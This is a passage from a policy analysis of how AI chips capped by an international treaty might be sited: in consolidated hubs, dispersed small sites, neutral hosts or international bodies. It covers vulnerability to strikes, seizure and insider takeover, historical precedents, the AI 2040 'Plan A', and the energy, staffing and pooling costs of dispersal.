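The host could then send trucks to collect the chips, but it would have a large stock of chips and no working cluster, as it would if the chips had been dispersed. A strike on the building could therefore delay the host by about as long as estimated earlier for scattered chips, though collecting them from one address would be quicker and some servers would have water or fire damage.

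Attackers would have to destroy about 97% of the chips, leaving fewer than 3,200 working, to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. If they destroyed 90%, the host could rehouse the remaining 10,000 and then complete the run in 116 days. A government that disables a hub therefore needs a way to keep the surviving chips from leaving, such as further strikes on the trucks that move them and the halls that house them, or a settlement that lets inspectors back in.

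### A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute

How much time would a larger campaign buy? A simulation from 2026 estimates this for the United States and China, without any treaty. It works in four steps:

1. Choose how much effective computation a dangerous AI system requires, counting both the chips' arithmetic and improvements in software.
2. Project each country's stock of chips and its distribution among clusters. China's share of the world's computing power falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the strikes.
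3. Remove some of the chips, some of the future supply, or both.
4. Calculate how much later each country reaches the target.

The simulated attacker can strike only the largest data centers, only the chip factories, or both. In the most extreme scenario, it destroys 90% of the defender's chips at the start and 90% of new ones each month. The defender always keeps building at its planned rate.

Destroying even 90% of the existing chips made little difference by itself, because new chips soon replaced them. Strikes on factories caused delays nearly ten times as long at their peak, but had less effect once the country had most of the chips it needed. An attack in the last year of development delayed superintelligence by at most three years in every scenario. To delay a great power by several years, strikes would have to hit several dozen targets on its territory and in its supply chain, each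 of which might contain several halls or grid connections.

In the simulation, the state can then respond by taking nine-tenths of its surviving chips, and of those it builds later, and giving them to its leading AI company. The company uses them all for AI research instead of serving customers. This response nearly cancelled the delay from a combined strike on data centers and factories. In some of the weaker scenarios, the leading project ended up with more computing power than it would have had without an attack.

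A simple formula explains that surprising result. Suppose the leading project uses a share s of the country's chips before the attack. A strike destroys a share d of all chips, and the state gives the project a share p of the survivors. The project then has a share (1 − d) × p of the original stock, so the strike makes it smaller only if:

d > 1 − s / p

With p at 90%, as in the simulation, the strike has to destroy the following share of the national stock before the leading project loses anything:

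| Project's share before the attack | Destruction needed to shrink it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 50% | 44% |

These figures cover only the chips existing on the day of the strike. Under a compute cap, the prohibited project would start with no chips, so every chip the government took would be a gain. If a strike destroyed 90% of a 100,000-chip stock and the government pooled 90% of the remaining 10,000, it would have 9,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 129 days.

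If a government can order the data centers that survive an attack to serve one project, it can give the same order to a thousand permitted sites even if there has been no attack. The owners can give the project's staff remote access without moving any servers. Much AI research doesn't need a single large cluster, because it consists of separate jobs such as small experiments and running copies of a model that help researchers write code. Spreading out the chips makes them less efficient for one large training run, but it doesn't prevent a government from taking control of them.

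The simulation probably makes commandeering look easier than it would be under a treaty, because it assumes the state can pool its chips within a month and leaves out inspectors and limits on data links. It probably also understates the effect of strikes under a treaty. In the simulation, most of the damage disappeared because both countries kept adding chips, but inspectors who tracked every new chip could stop a violator from replacing what it lost. Consolidation would also reduce the number of targets from several dozen clusters to perhaps three hubs. The three-year figure is only a rough guide because the simulation depends on many uncertain forecasts, including how quickly software improves.

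### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centers to strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure the project needs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* contrasts this threat of preemptive sabotage with nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack.

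The theory implies that each country should be able to find and damage the other's important clusters. Hubs make this possible. If a country has three, its rivals know what to target, and they can more easily present a strike on three sites than a strike on 930 as a limited action tied to negotiations. A government that agrees to consolidate its chips therefore makes the threat against itself more credible and gives other parties more reason to trust it.

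Critics doubt that this would last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that more efficient software, better hardware and distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing AI. Destroying hubs would then no longer stop a project. A treaty that capped total chips and restricted AI research could delay this, but the growth of distributed training described earlier suggests that it is getting closer.

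The same paper describes a scenario in which a government wrongly concludes its rival is training a dangerous model in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. The government fires missiles at the building and risks nuclear war. Declared hubs lower this risk, because inspectors know what was running there until the day they left. With many small sites, an attacker would have to guess which ones were part of the training run, and a wrong guess could destroy a hospital's computers.

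Acting on even a correct guess would be dangerous against the United States or China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons. Bahrain and the UAE have none, and Iran was already at war when it attacked. The Gulf strikes are good evidence that drones can disable a data center, but little evidence of whether a government would dare to bomb one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. If the parties doubt that anyone would, the threat to bomb a hub would be a weak deterrent.

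### A takeover from inside

Unlike a host government seizing a hub, a faction would face opposition from both the government and the inspectors. It would need to hold the site, the power supply and enough skilled staff until the model was finished. That would take 12 days at a hub of 100,000 chips, and a determined military unit might hold out that long. If the same chips were split among ten hubs, finishing the model at one of them would take almost four months, and few governments would let a rebel group occupy a known building for that long.

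With small sites, the faction would have to hold about 75 of them for a year, or all 1,000 for 45 days, while the government could cut the power or data line to any of them. Dispersal protects much better against such a faction than against the host government, which can order the sites to cooperate. The government could also protect a single hub more thoroughly, with a guard force whose commander doesn't answer to the hub's managers and an electricity supply that someone else controls.

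Managers or technicians might try to take over the chips without physically seizing any site. If one team administers all the small sites remotely, an insider with its passwords could put a hidden job on hundreds of them in an afternoon. The sites would then be as exposed to insiders as a single hub, however far apart they were. To limit this risk, the parties would have to require separate owners or administrators and ensure that no one acting alone could start a job on more than a few sites.

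An insider might also want the model rather than the chips. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, because a model is stored in files that someone can copy. Every site that answers customers' requests needs a copy of the model it runs. Spreading the chips across a thousand sites could therefore give a thief a thousand places to try, each with fewer guards than a hub.

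## Could a neutral country or a multinational body hold the chips?

A government would find it harder to seize its country's permitted chips if they were abroad, beyond the reach of its police. The country's companies could still use the chips over the network, and inspectors would still have only a few sites to guard.

Moving the chips abroad would not end the danger of seizure, since the new host could take them. The owner could also still start a forbidden run, because anyone with remote access to the chips can load a job from another continent. But the host could stop the run by cutting the power. It would have up to 12 days to do so, the time 100,000 chips would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

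Each design must specify who owns the chips, who guards them, who can switch them off, and what happens to them if the agreement fails.

| Design | Owner | Guards | Who can switch off | If the agreement fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub at home | Domestic companies | Home government | Home government | It keeps a working cluster |
| Neutral host | Foreign companies or governments | Host | Host, and anyone the treaty adds | Host decides who gets the chips |
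| International body | The body | Its own staff inside, host's police outside | The members, by vote | Members dispute the chips, and the host has them |
| Export under license | Host's companies and foreign cloud firms | Host | Host | Host keeps the chips but loses new parts |
| Plan A | The United States or China | Owner's staff, who couldn't hold off the rival's army | Either rival | Owner destroys the chips |

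### Finding a neutral host

A small country without an AI industry would gain little from seizing a hub for its own use, because it would also need engineers, training code and data. But it could hand the hub, worth about $3.1 billion, to a government that has all three. A small host is also easy to coerce. A great power that wanted to finish a forbidden training run would only need to keep the host from acting for 12 days, and threatening its trade or promising military protection might be enough.

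Building abroad need not cost much more. Servers and other computing equipment make up most of the price of a data center and cost about the same everywhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Delay matters much more, since doubling the price of electricity would cost an American site less than opening a year late. In Carnegie's ranking of possible locations, the United Arab Emirates would drop to fourth if war slowed its projects by a year and a half. India would climb from fifth to second, past Finland, Canada and the United States, if it built a year faster.

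None of those countries is obviously neutral between Washington and Beijing. Finland and Canada are American allies, India has a border dispute with China, and the Emirates depend on American chips. Building in a country that both sides accepted would probably take longer, and the parties would have to bear the delay.

### What happened when countries kept valuable things abroad

The closest precedent for a neutral store is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for the core of one large power reactor, for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the first $50 million in 2006, with money from the investor Warren Buffett. The IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010, Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in 2015, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The IAEA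 owns it, a Kazakh plant stores it, and the IAEA's director general decides whether a country qualifies to buy. No country had drawn on the bank by 2025.

The arrangement has been peaceful, but it has hardly been tested. The uranium sits in sealed cylinders and no economy depends on it from day to day, whereas a hub would run customers' work around the clock. The first delivery also came 13 years after the first offer, which is far too long for an agreement that has to be in place before the next generation of models.

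Owning a share of a plant does not guarantee access to its output when another country holds the plant, as Iran found in the 1980s. France and four other European countries founded Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden left, and in 1975 Iran took over the Swedish 10% share through a joint company with the French. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards the plant. After the 1979 revolution, the new government stopped paying and cancelled its orders. When it later asked for uranium, France refused.

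The two governments quarrelled over the loan until 1991, when France agreed to a settlement worth about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium from the plant, and Iranian officials have cited the case ever since as a reason to enrich at home. France was the main owner as well as the host, so Eurodif is weak evidence about neutral hosts. It does show that a shareholding doesn't guarantee supply. Because the plant was on its soil, France could withhold the uranium without seizing anything. The host of a chip hub could do the same by disconnecting a foreign customer.

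Another transfer by Iran worked better for other governments. In December 2015, under the nuclear deal, Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The United States left the deal in 2018, and when Iran began to rebuild its stock the following year, it had to enrich new uranium. Sending the uranium abroad therefore lengthened breakout time even after the deal began to fail. But Iran gave up that uranium for good in exchange for natural uranium, whereas a country that sends its chips abroad expects to keep using them.

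Estonia, which has feared for its government records since a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, keeps copies of its most important databases in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's officials can't enter this "data embassy" without Estonia's permission. A treaty on chips could copy that agreement's ban on searches and seizure by the host, but it couldn't give the owner of a hub an embassy's full immunity, because then nobody could check what the chips were doing. Inspectors would need a right of entry that the owner couldn't withdraw. Saudi Arabia is interested in a similar idea for AI, and in April 2025 its regulator published a draft law that would let foreign governments run data centers in the kingdom under their own law.

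The existing Gulf hubs depend on US export licenses. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. By the earlier conversion, each full allotment equals about 88,000 H100s and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 13 days. Washington could punish a breach by withholding new chips, repairs and software. Those measures would take months or years to hurt, so they would deter a host that wants to keep doing business with American suppliers but do little to stop one that has decided to finish a single run.

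| Precedent | Could the users trust the host? | Could someone coerce the host? | Could someone attack the site? | What the users or host gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel bank | Probably. Kazakhstan had given up its Soviet warheads by 1995 | Yes. Shipments cross Russia or China | Yes, but for little gain | Buyers must accept full IAEA safeguards |
| Eurodif | Iran could not | Iran pressed France for a decade and got money, not uranium | Not a serious risk | Iran lost the uranium it had paid towards |
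| Data embassy | So far, yes | With difficulty. Luxembourg is in the EU and NATO | Only in a wider war | Very little, since the originals stay in Estonia |
| Gulf hubs | Washington relies on licenses more than trust | Yes, by its suppliers and its neighbors | Yes, as Iran showed in 2026 | The hosts accepted American security rules and reporting |

### An international body as owner

If no single country is acceptable, several could own the chips together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it straddles the border between Switzerland and France. Its member states govern it through a council, and neither Swiss nor French police may enter without CERN's consent.

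Although joint ownership protected CERN from its host countries, its members could still cut off a country that used the laboratory. In 2024 CERN's council ended its cooperation with Russia and Belarus because of the war in Ukraine. Russia had never been a member state, but its institutes had helped to build detectors that remain at the laboratory. A country that put chips into a common hub would run the same risk of losing access while its equipment stayed behind.

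Several proposals would pool AI work internationally. *Enhancing Global AI Governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, asks the G7 countries to back an institution that designs international standards for managing computing power. Standards alone would leave the chips with whoever has them now. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a partnership of mid-sized "bridge powers" that would build leading models together. By its estimate, the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. The partnership would therefore start with at most about a tenth, and a hub for its own chips would do little about those under American and Chinese control.

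Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors an international project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Forethought expects this project to be more feasible than one led by the United Nations and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. It would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China. That last drawback nearly rules it out as a custodian of chips, because China has no reason to leave its chips with a body it doesn't belong to.

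A body that did include both powers would have to decide how many members it takes to switch the hub off. Suppose that any one government would shut it down without good cause with a probability of 2% a year, and would act against a real breach 80% of the time. If m governments decide independently and any one of them can act:

chance of a wrongful shutdown within ten years = 1 − 0.98^(10 × m)

chance that nobody stops a breach = 0.2^m

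The table adds a case in which three out of five have to agree.

| Who can switch the hub off | Wrongful shutdown within ten years | Breach goes unstopped |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 18% | 20% |
| Either of two | 33% | 4% |
| Any of five | 64% | 0.03% |
| Three of five together | Under 0.1% | 6% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Giving many governments their own off switch makes a forbidden run nearly impossible, but it also makes the hub nearly unusable. A vote causes far fewer wrongful shutdowns but stops somewhat fewer real breaches. However, governments don't decide independently. Allies vote together, and a great power that had started a forbidden run would spend those 12 days lobbying the other members. The vote would have to finish within days, and on-site inspectors would need the authority to pause the chips during it.

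### Plan A puts the chips within the rival's reach

Plan A doesn't need a host that both sides trust, because it relies on both sides being able to get rid of the chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation and not as a prediction. The United States and China agree in 2029 to pause all new training runs while each inspects the other's data centers. Research resumes in 2030 under common rules, and both countries go on adding chips. The project's researchers prefer that AI improve through bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, since nobody can recall a published algorithm but anyone with access can switch off a data center. In the scenario the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

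All those extra chips would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, explains the worry in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the race restarted after some years, the racers would have perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped, and everything would go faster. He wants a collapse to put both countries back roughly where they were before the deal. The plan tries to achieve this with four rules:

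1. **Location.** The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. Chips from before the deal are a separate matter.
2. **Switches.** Either government can halt the chips at any time. The aim is to build this into the chips with cryptography, and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that cruder switches may have to do until the technology is ready.
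3. **Destruction.** If the deal collapses, China can move on the American halls in Mongolia, and the Americans wreck the chips as they leave. In Canada the roles are reversed.
4. **Reserves.** Each side falls back on an agreed stock in "cold storage". It is smaller than the stock in use, and the two reserves reflect the balance of power before the deal.

Over time the parties could add to the reserves. One suggestion is to include models trained with safer but more expensive methods. Another is to include large numbers of specialized chips with such a model built permanently into their circuits, so that they can't run anything else.

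Plan A's hosts, Canada and Mongolia, are far from neutral. Canada is an American ally, and Mongolia borders only Russia and China. Plan A chose them because the owner could not hope to defend its chips there. It warns that if a site were much further from the rival, the two countries might fight over it, the owner might manage to keep it, or neither might bother to destroy it. An owner that knows it can't hold a site in Mongolia does best to destroy the chips itself, so no missile strike is needed. By this reasoning, the loss should be tolerable for both sides, because trying to grab the chips gains nothing and each side still has its reserve.

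The authors put this much effort into planning for the deal's end because they think it is quite likely. One of them, relying on a colleague's analysis, estimates a chance of about 50% that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade in its first ten years. The same author estimates a chance of about 20% that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the other side to act. The outcome would be worse in the covert case, by a factor of about 1.3. If that factor measures harm, breakdown still carries about twice the expected harm (0.5 against 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26).

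These are personal judgements, and the 20% depends on the earlier estimate of how much computing power a country could hide. The ranking still matters for siting. People who think secret cheating is the bigger danger will want to spend on searching, while people who expect the treaty to collapse openly will care more about where the lawful chips are when it does.

### Objections to Plan A

The people who proposed the plan don't expect governments to adopt it. Hamamoto reports that they put the chance at 3% to 15%, and 80,000 Hours gives 5% to 20%. Their critics mostly object to the politics.

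In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign countries with their own interests. Hosts would bargain over security guarantees, access to the technology and a share of the profits. He also doubts that exposed chips would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, but these data centers would be valuable and defenseless. That could tempt a rival to seize or sabotage them early, or lead the owner to destroy them in response to a false alarm.

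The comparison with missiles is only half right, because the owner of a chip hub is under less pressure to "use it or lose it." A government that fears losing its missiles can fire them within minutes, but one that fears losing a hub must first finish a training run while its rival holds a switch. The rival is still under real pressure to move early, because whoever arrives before the staff have wrecked the chips gets a working hub.

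*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan describes in detail how each side could cripple the other but includes little on how they would settle a dispute before that point. In the scenario, a quarrel about a risky training method ends with the two presidents bargaining on the phone. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is supposed to limit the influence of raw power. It adds that experts would argue about whether a given AI project is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A government could also trigger the destruction of both countries' chips for unrelated reasons. Beijing, for example, might gain from doing so if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's.

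One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. In this view, even a loose arrangement is better than an unregulated race. That may be true for the world as a whole, but the adoption problem remains. A minister who has to sign will weigh a vague future danger from AI against a definite new power for the country's main rival, and the missing procedure makes that power look worse.

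Destroying enough of the chips would also be difficult in practice. The scenario starts 2029 with about 200 million H100-equivalents, so the owners would have to destroy about 99.7% of the stock to undo the growth to 60 billion. If 1% survived, the remaining 600 million would be three times the world total when the deal began. A crew inside the building can destroy chips more thoroughly than a drone can from outside, but it would need to rehearse and have the tools ready, and each country would want proof that the other had done the job properly.

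Supplying the electricity would be just as hard. At the earlier figure of 1 kW for an H100, 60 billion H100-equivalents would draw 60,000 GW. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold each year from the H100's launch in 2022, the same computing power would need roughly 200 GW by 2034, still more than all the power stations in Canada and Mongolia could supply today. Deliveries to Mongolia would also have to cross Russian or Chinese territory or airspace, so the rival could delay the buildup without breaking the deal.

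### Would the same rules work under a fixed cap?

Plan A is designed for a growing stock, so new chips can go straight from the factory to Mongolia or Canada and the old ones don't have to move. Under a fixed cap, nearly all the chips already exist, and most are in the owner's own country. Sending 100,000 H100s abroad in their servers would mean moving about 1,600 tonnes, or some 15 loads for a large cargo aircraft. This is manageable, but every chip would have to go through transit, the stage at which smugglers have had the most success.

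The reserves are a bigger problem. In Plan A, a collapse is meant to return both countries to an earlier and more equal starting point, after which they may well race again, while a cap is meant to give other governments time to respond. A country with 100,000 chips in cold storage at home could plug them in and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days, plus the time to set up the cluster. To guarantee other governments a year, the reserve would have to stay below about 3,200 chips, and a government that gets back only 3,200 chips after destroying the rest has much less reason to accept the arrangement.

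Because reserve chips are idle, inspectors could rely on seals, and the parties could spread the chips across many sites without slowing any customer's work. They could split a reserve of 100,000 among 32 sealed stores of about 3,100 chips each, too few in any one store to finish the run within a year. If a powered hall were waiting, though, the warning would last only about seven weeks, which is the time needed to unpack the crates, reconnect the chips and finish the run.

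## What does ordinary use of the chips lose when they are split among small sites?

For chips that serve customers, small sites use more electricity for the same work, need more staff per chip and leave more chips idle. These losses are small down to about 10,000 H100s per site, noticeable at 1,000 and heavy at 100. Chips in sealed storage avoid them because nobody is using those chips.

### Electricity

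Operators measure a site's energy overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = all the electricity the site uses / the electricity its computers use

At a PUE of 1.5, cooling, power conversion and lighting use half as much electricity as the computers. EU rules now require data centers of at least 500 kW to report their consumption. The consultancy EY and the research institute Borderstep analyzed the first reports for the European Commission in *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*. The last column of the table converts the study's size classes into numbers of H100s, based on the maximum power of a DGX H100 server.

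| Installed computer power | Average PUE | H100s it can run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 kW | 1.63 | 80 to 390 |
| 500 kW to 1 MW | 1.64 | 390 to 780 |
| 1 to 2 MW | 1.55 | 780 to 1,600 |
| 2 to 10 MW | 1.47 | 1,600 to 7,800 |
| Above 10 MW | 1.21 | More than 7,800 |

Efficiency improves most at 10 MW. But only about a third of the EU's data centers reported, and only about 50 in the largest size class gave usable figures. Large sites also tend to be newer, which explains part of their advantage. In the smallest class, many owners reported voluntarily, and their sites are probably more efficient than average.

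Small data centers tend to be less energy-efficient elsewhere too. In a worldwide survey by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, 37% of sites under 1 MW had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 67% of sites over 20 MW (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025, *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*). Small sites often have old equipment, little money for upgrades and trouble attracting skilled staff.

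A new small site could avoid the first of these problems. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent data centers routinely reach a PUE of 1.3 or better where the climate allows efficient cooling. The survey average was 1.52. Giving larger sites more weight lowers it to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). That 0.16 gap is a cautious estimate of how much size lowers PUE, and the 0.42 gap between the top and bottom rows of the European table is a generous one.

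If 100,000 H100s and their servers draw 100 MW on average, they use 876 GWh a year, which costs $66 million at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume. Each 0.1 increase in PUE adds $6.6 million, so moving the chips from a hub to sites of 1,000 would add only about $22 million a year.

The price of power may matter more than the overhead. A hub can connect to the high-voltage grid, while a small site gets its power through the local network and usually pays more per unit. Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would cost the dispersed layouts about $14 million a year.

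### Buildings

A data center's cost depends more on its location than on its size. In the United States and Canada, a new one costs $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt before the chips, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures reported in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. The property firm's mid-range figures for Asia run from $6.5 million in Taiwan to $16 million in Japan, according to TechNode Global. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) attributes regional differences to factors such as energy supply, water, cooling, land and network connections.

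KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) prices cloud sites of a single size, 30 MW. Construction costs between $6.7 million per megawatt in Spain and $8.5 million in the United Kingdom. Electrical and cooling equipment adds about $3.5 million to $3.8 million, for a total of roughly $11 million per megawatt.

Very small sites cost more because they need proportionally more backup equipment. Large data centers commonly use diesel generators of 3.5 to 4 MW each, according to McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs*. A building that needs ten generators can cover a failure by buying an eleventh, which adds 10% to its generator costs. A site that needs only one has to buy a second, which doubles its generator costs, although it can use smaller units.

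Savings of this kind run out at a few tens of megawatts. Most developers enlarge a campus by repeating the same building, each with its own backup systems, so the tenth building costs about as much as the first. Even the largest cloud companies mostly stay in this range. The median American site in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses 209 GWh a year, an average load of 24 MW, which is enough for about 20,000 H100s. The middle half of the sites run at 15 to 33 MW. But in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), the share of sites with at least 30 MW of computing capacity rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2026.

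Some permitted work could do without most of this equipment. *Compute at Scale* (2023) put ordinary construction at $5 million to $15 million per megawatt, but reported that cryptocurrency miners, who can tolerate interruptions, had built for as little as $500,000. A small site that processes documents overnight could save money the same way, but one that answers customers all day could not.

### Staff and guards

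A data center needs people on duty day and night, however few chips it has. One of KPMG's interviewees says keeping one post filled all year takes four people. Another says the same staff can run from 30 to 80 MW. But KPMG finds that staffing per megawatt falls only modestly with size, so the second interviewee's site may have had unusually few staff.

Security costs rise with the number of guard posts rather than with megawatts. Operators save most on a campus, where several buildings share a gatehouse, patrols and a control room. They lose that saving if a rule keeps sites far apart.

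The table gives staffing estimates for the 100,000-chip stock. The figure for the hub comes from *Compute at Scale*, which cites a report from Meta of about 100 permanent jobs at a large data center. The estimate for the 10,000-chip sites is a little over half the number of people that KPMG's labor and security costs at 30 MW would pay for at $100,000 each. The 1,000-chip sites have one technician and one guard at all hours.

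| Layout | People per site | People in total | People per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 100,000 chips | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 sites of 10,000 | 25 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 100 sites of 1,000 | 8 | 800 | 8 |
| 1,000 sites of 100, always staffed | 8 | 8,000 | 80 |
| 1,000 sites of 100, shared staff | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

Employing eight thousand people would cost $800 million a year, slightly more than the chips, which cost $775 million a year if the owner writes off their $3.1 billion price over four years. No owner would pay that, so small sites would share traveling technicians and rely on cameras and locks. This would save money but weaken the protection against theft that a treaty needs.

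Small sites would also be harder to staff. More than half of the operators Donnellan and colleagues surveyed in 2026 had difficulty filling jobs, and a thousand scattered sites would need workers in places where few technicians live.

### Why one large pool needs fewer chips

Customer demand varies, so an owner needs more chips than are busy on average. A large pool needs a smaller proportion of spare chips, for the same reason that a bank with a million customers can keep a smaller share of its deposits in cash than a bank with a hundred.

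Suppose that each job occupies one chip, that jobs start independently of one another, and that a site can't pass jobs to another site. The number of busy chips then varies around its average m with a standard deviation of about √m. An owner who keeps a margin of two standard deviations has enough chips about 98% of the time:

chips needed = m + 2 × √m

If demand averages 10,000 busy chips, the standard deviation is 100 and a single pool needs 10,200. If the same demand is split among 100 sites that average 100 busy chips each, the standard deviation at each site is 10, so each needs 120 chips and together they need 12,000, about 18% more. A busy hour for one group of customers usually coincides with a quiet one for another, but separate sites can't use each other's idle chips.

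The 18% depends heavily on the size of the jobs. If each job needs g chips, the formula becomes:

chips needed = m + 2 × √(g × m)

| Demand averaging 10,000 busy chips | One pool | 100 sites | Extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip handles 25 small requests at once | 10,040 | 10,400 | 4% |
| Each job needs one chip | 10,200 | 12,000 | 18% |
| Each job needs 16 chips | 10,800 | 18,000 | 67% |
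| One-chip jobs, and national demand also swings by 10% | 12,010 | 12,830 | 7% |

The first row is closest to a chatbot, because one chip can serve many people at once. The third is closer to a research team adapting a model to its own data on two servers. In the last row, 10% is the standard deviation of a swing in demand that affects all sites together, such as when the working day starts at the same hour across the country. Both layouts need enough chips to cover it, so pooling has a smaller relative advantage.

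Under a fixed cap, the owner can't buy the extra chips, so less work gets done. With one-chip jobs and the same margin, a hub of 100,000 chips can keep 99.4% of them busy on average. Sites of 10,000 can keep 98% busy, sites of 1,000 about 94%, and sites of 100 only 82%.

The assumption that sites can't share jobs is the easiest to drop. A cloud company could run a dispatcher, a program that sends each job to a site with room for it. The dispatcher would need very little bandwidth because text requests are tiny. The sites wouldn't have to exchange data, so limits on the links between them could stay in force. Splitting up the chips would then lose almost none of the benefit of pooling them.

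But one operator could then start work at every site, which would defeat the purpose of having separate administrators, which is to protect against insiders. Parties that choose dispersal therefore have to trade some of that protection for efficiency. They could compromise by letting each administrator pool the work of perhaps ten sites. Ten pooled sites of 100 chips would lose about as much as one site of 1,000, and a thief with one administrator's password would gain access to 1% of all the chips.

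### Which work suits a small site?

Running a finished model for customers suits small sites best because it needs far less traffic between machines than training does, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured.

A model with 72 billion parameters takes about 73 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so two chips can hold the model with room for customers' conversations. A site of 100 chips could run 50 copies.

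Small sites are particularly useful where data is sensitive or too bulky to send. A hospital with 100 terabytes of scans would need about nine days to upload them over a line of 1 gigabit per second, but a server in its basement could start processing them at once. A factory that uses a model to control machinery may also want the chips nearby, so that a broken cable doesn't stop production.

The largest models are a worse fit, though a small site can still run them. The 671-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier needs 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in an eight-chip H100 server. Each copy would take two servers, so a site of 100 chips could run six copies. If one server fails, the site loses a sixth of its capacity.

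Newer hardware makes the problem worse. One GB300 rack counts as about 180 H100-equivalents, so a site limited to 100 could not own one. It could buy the same chips in eight-chip servers, but it would lose the fast connections among all 72 chips that make the rack attractive for large models. Most existing buildings couldn't house such a rack either. A GB300 rack draws about 135 kW, and in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 76% of operators had no rack that draws 30 kW or more. Liquid cooling adds 7% to 10% to construction costs, according to consultancy figures used in Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*.

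Splitting chips among small sites would most affect tightly coupled simulations, such as weather forecasting or modeling airflow around a wing. Each chip calculates one part of the physical space and needs its neighbors' latest results before it can take the next step. Low-communication training methods don't help, because they average separately trained copies of a model, and the different parts of a simulation can't be averaged. A forecast that takes 1,000 chips two hours would take at least 20 hours on a site with 100 chips, and much of it would be out of date by then. Weather services and engineering companies would need an exemption from a low site cap, or access to a few larger sites under closer supervision.

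### What do users lose when the chips are gathered?

Consolidation puts most of its burden on people who own small clusters. Under the MIRI draft, a laboratory with 100 H100s would have to send them to a declared facility. Its chips, worth $3.1 million, lose about $65,000 in value each month over a four-year life, so each idle month during the move wastes about 2% of the purchase price. The laboratory would then pay rent at the hub while its own server room stood empty. The hub would also need about 1 MW of spare capacity for every 1,000 chips that arrive, and somebody would have to pay for it in advance at $11 million per megawatt.

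The draft also asks parties to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, because mixed buildings are harder to monitor. A company that keeps its chips beside its databases would have to separate the two and send data between them. The drafters acknowledge that this inconvenience might outweigh the benefit to inspectors, so the provision is one of the easier ones to relax.

Distance itself adds little delay. Light in fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a hub 1,000 km away adds roughly 10 milliseconds to each round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice, but a robot arm that has to react within a few milliseconds could not use the hub.

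Dependence on a remote operator is a more serious problem. The operator can raise prices, change its terms or suspend an account, and customers who have given up their own chips have little to bargain with. The parties could reduce this risk by letting several competing companies rent halls in the same hub.

A failure at a hub also affects everyone at once. If every site is down for one day a year on average, both layouts lose the same number of chip-days. But with 1,000 sites, about three are down on a typical day and most customers never notice, while with one hub the whole country loses its AI services for a day. Users with critical needs would want at least two hubs, with enough spare capacity at each to take on the other's most urgent work.

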